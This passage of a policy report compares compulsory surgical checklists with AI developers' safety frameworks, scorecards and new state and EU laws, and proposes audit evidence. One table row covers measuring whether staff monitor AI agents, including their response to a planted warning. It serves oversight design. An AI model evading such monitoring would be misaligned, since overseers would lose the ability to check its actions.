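Scotland's programme was also compulsory, and its results are evidence that mandates can produce more than paperwork. Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues describe in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* how nurses or doctors led the work locally between 2008 and 2010. Staff from across the country met twice a year to compare methods. Hospitals tracked how often each operating theatre used the checklist and posted charts of the results where staff could see them.

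The death rate after surgery in Scotland barely changed from 2000 to 2007, then fell quickly while hospitals were introducing the checklist. By 2014 it was about 37% lower than expected from the earlier trend. Patients who had no operation saw no similar fall, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely cause.

But Ramsay and colleagues had no comparison country, and better surgical technique or anaesthesia could have improved outcomes in the same years. The checklist also arrived as part of a wider safety programme, and the study did not measure how well teams used it. Its co-authors included Haynes, Gawande and a senior Scottish government official. The results are encouraging, but these limitations weaken the evidence despite the sample of 6.8 million operations.

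England is the closest comparison, since it made the same checklist compulsory without giving hospitals much help. Haynes and Gawande say staff there documented the checklist at very high rates but used it meaningfully only in some places. They have an interest in defending the checklist, but observers in British operating theatres found a similar gap between documentation and use.

Gillespie and Marshall (2015), in *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery*, reviewed 35 studies and found that reported compliance with the time-out ranged from 19% to 100%. In 15 of the studies, hospitals had little or no plan for introducing the checklist. They favour regulation that begins with persuasion and practical help and reserves sanctions for those who still don't comply, an approach closer to Scotland's than to Ontario's.

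### How safety frameworks spread

In AI, the nearest thing to a required checklist is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, helped originate the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies later made the same promise.

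METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks that December. So ten months after the deadline, at least eight of the 20 companies had not kept a simple public promise to publish one. Even so, frameworks spread faster than most medical practices in this report, going from one to 12 in a little over two years. Writing a policy disrupts few people's work, and governments and competitors were watching.

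METR compared what the 12 contain:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight, internal or external | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
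| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Several safety frameworks lack the elements that would burden a developer most. Amazon and xAI, for example, set conditions for halting a release but not for halting development. Five companies don't commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, although a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

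The wording also varies widely. OpenAI commits not to release a model above its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Cohere focuses on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, while most of the others focus on catastrophes such as biological attacks.

We also learn little about alignment techniques from the frameworks. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI list misalignment or loss of control among the main threats they cover. A company could fully comply with most of these policies without using inoculation prompting or keeping reasoning traces away from its graders. METR's comparison covers only the written policies, so it can't show whether companies follow them.

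### What the scorecards measure

Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored each company's public disclosures against these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

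A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. Some companies that scored zero may have had good security and understandably kept the details private. A company could also score well by publicizing security that doesn't work.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has experts grade companies instead. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel graded eight developers using public information and survey answers the institute had collected from the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba each got a D or D−. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

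The experts could judge whether a plan made sense as well as whether it existed. But they had no routine access to training records or internal messages, so they depended on what the companies chose to reveal. Both scorecards can identify companies that have disclosed almost nothing. A high score is harder to interpret because, like 99% checklist compliance, it may not reflect what people actually do.

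### Do the new laws check documents or conduct?

Governments have begun turning some of these promises into law:

| Rule | Main requirements | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Mostly documents, though breaking one's own framework is illegal |
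| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Mostly documents and incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Possibly conduct, depending on what auditors can see |
| EU code of practice | Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, test their models and report serious incidents | Documents and some testing of models |

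The California law requires more than publication. In the passage that METR quotes, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A company that promises a test before every release and then skips one has therefore broken the law. But the law doesn't provide for routine inspections, so the state would probably learn of the missed test only through an employee, an incident or the company itself.

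California also lets developers decide most of what they promise. Suppose one company promises to have outsiders test every model but misses one test in ten. A rival promises only to "consider" outside testing and never does any. The first company is safer, but it is the only one that has broken the law. Its lawyers could reasonably advise it to promise less in the next version of its framework, and all 12 frameworks allow for updates.

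The EU code sets somewhat firmer limits on what a company can write. Signatories' risk levels must be measurable, and at least one must be a level that the model has not yet reached. This prevents a developer from defining its levels so vaguely that nobody could tell when a model had reached one. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act behind it is binding and allows European officials to demand documents and run their own tests on models.

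Illinois could come closest to checking what companies do. An auditor who can pick a training run and look at its records could find out whether the company did what it promised. Just reading the framework and interviewing the head of safety would add little to what the scorecards already show.

### The case for and against mandates

The strongest argument for a mandate is that it reaches organizations that would never volunteer, or would volunteer and then give up. The 14 South Carolina hospitals that finished the programme performed nearly 40% of the state's inpatient surgery. If the programme lowered their deaths by 22%, the statewide benefit was about 9% (0.22 × 0.40), close to the 8.5% fall in Ontario, where hospitals had little support but all took part. Self-selection could explain the South Carolina result, and chance could explain Ontario's. But the figures show how a mandate with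 mediocre results can do as much good as an excellent programme that most organizations don't complete.

Reaching everyone matters even more for AI risks where a single careless developer could cause a disaster despite high standards at the other companies. A mandate also helps a developer that wants to delay a release for testing, because it falls less far behind its rivals when they must run the same test. Within the company, the head of safety can tell colleagues that the test is legally required, which is easier than persuading each of them that it is worth the delay.

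Critics worry that mandates lock in a practice too early. Britain adopted the surgical checklist nationally on the basis of one uncontrolled study. The results that followed were disappointing, and some researchers called for a rethink of policies that make the checklist compulsory, as Cristancho, Lingard and Mitchell note in a review of the research. AI methods change much faster than surgical practices. A law written in early 2025 might have required classifiers like Anthropic's first version, and companies might then have had little reason to develop its successor, which uses much less compute.

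Lawmakers have mostly avoided that mistake by letting developers write their own frameworks, but this means a weak framework can satisfy the law. More detailed rules would make it harder to comply with weak promises, but would go out of date sooner. One compromise is to specify the result and let developers choose the method. For example, a rule could require a developer to show that outside testers rarely get weapons instructions out of its chatbot.

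Mandates can also reward the appearance of compliance. In Ontario, managers questioned nurses who recorded a checklist as incomplete, but not those who recorded it as complete. Medicare's reliance on billing codes had a similar weakness. Shlegeris's model of safety and usefulness predicts that AI developers under outside pressure will also choose measures that look good on paper.

Once nearly every hospital reports 99%, the figures can also no longer be used to tell good hospitals from bad ones, and an honest hospital that reports 75% looks like the worst in the province. A regulator can reduce this problem by treating a failure more leniently when the hospital reports it than when an inspector discovers it.

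On balance, the hospital evidence favours a mandate combined with practical support and independent checks of use. Scotland had the mandate and the support, but its study did not independently check use. A mandate that relies on self-reporting is much easier to introduce, but Ontario's experience suggests that it can quickly produce near-perfect figures that are a very poor measure of real use.

### What an audit would have to observe

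Observing a few hundred operations could have helped Ontario explain why deaths fell only slightly. Proper use of the checklist in 90% of operations would have suggested that the practice itself was weak, while a rate of 20% would have suggested that teams were often recording the checklist as done without using it properly. Some of the staff whom Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed asked for random audits of this kind by people from outside the operating team.

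A few observations can reveal a large gap between reported and actual compliance. Suppose a hospital reports 97.6% compliance but teams carry out the checklist accurately in 73.6% of operations, as in the American audio study. The chance that they would do so in all of 20 randomly chosen operations is 0.736^20, or about 0.2%. Even three or four failures in 20 would make the reported figure very doubtful.

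The auditor has to choose which occasions to check, though. A hospital knows how many operations it performed, but an AI developer could leave experimental training runs or internal models off its list. An auditor could compare the list with records of computing use, where a large run is hard to hide, then pick some runs at random and see whether the promised checks took place.

What counts as good evidence depends on the promise:

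| Promise | Paperwork | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities before every release | A published test report | Dated records for every model, including those used only inside the company |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | A description of the method | The auditor tries the same tests and can't get much better results |
| Dangerous results stop a release | A clause in the framework | Records of failed tests, delays and overrides, and of who made each decision |
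| Staff monitor AI agents | A statement that monitoring exists | The share of agent activity the monitor received, and how staff responded to a planted warning |

The record of overrides may reveal the most. If a company has released 30 models and no safety test has ever delayed one, the models may all have been safe, the tests may be too easy for any model to fail, or managers may be ignoring the results. To find out which, the auditor would need to read what staff wrote when a result was close to the threshold, and to speak to them without their managers present.

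Because software can record every training run and test, an auditor could examine a run from six months earlier, when nobody knew which runs would be audited. This works only if the law requires developers to keep those records and gives auditors access to them. The auditor also needs some independence from the developer, because a company that can freely replace its auditor can use that threat to discourage unfavorable findings.
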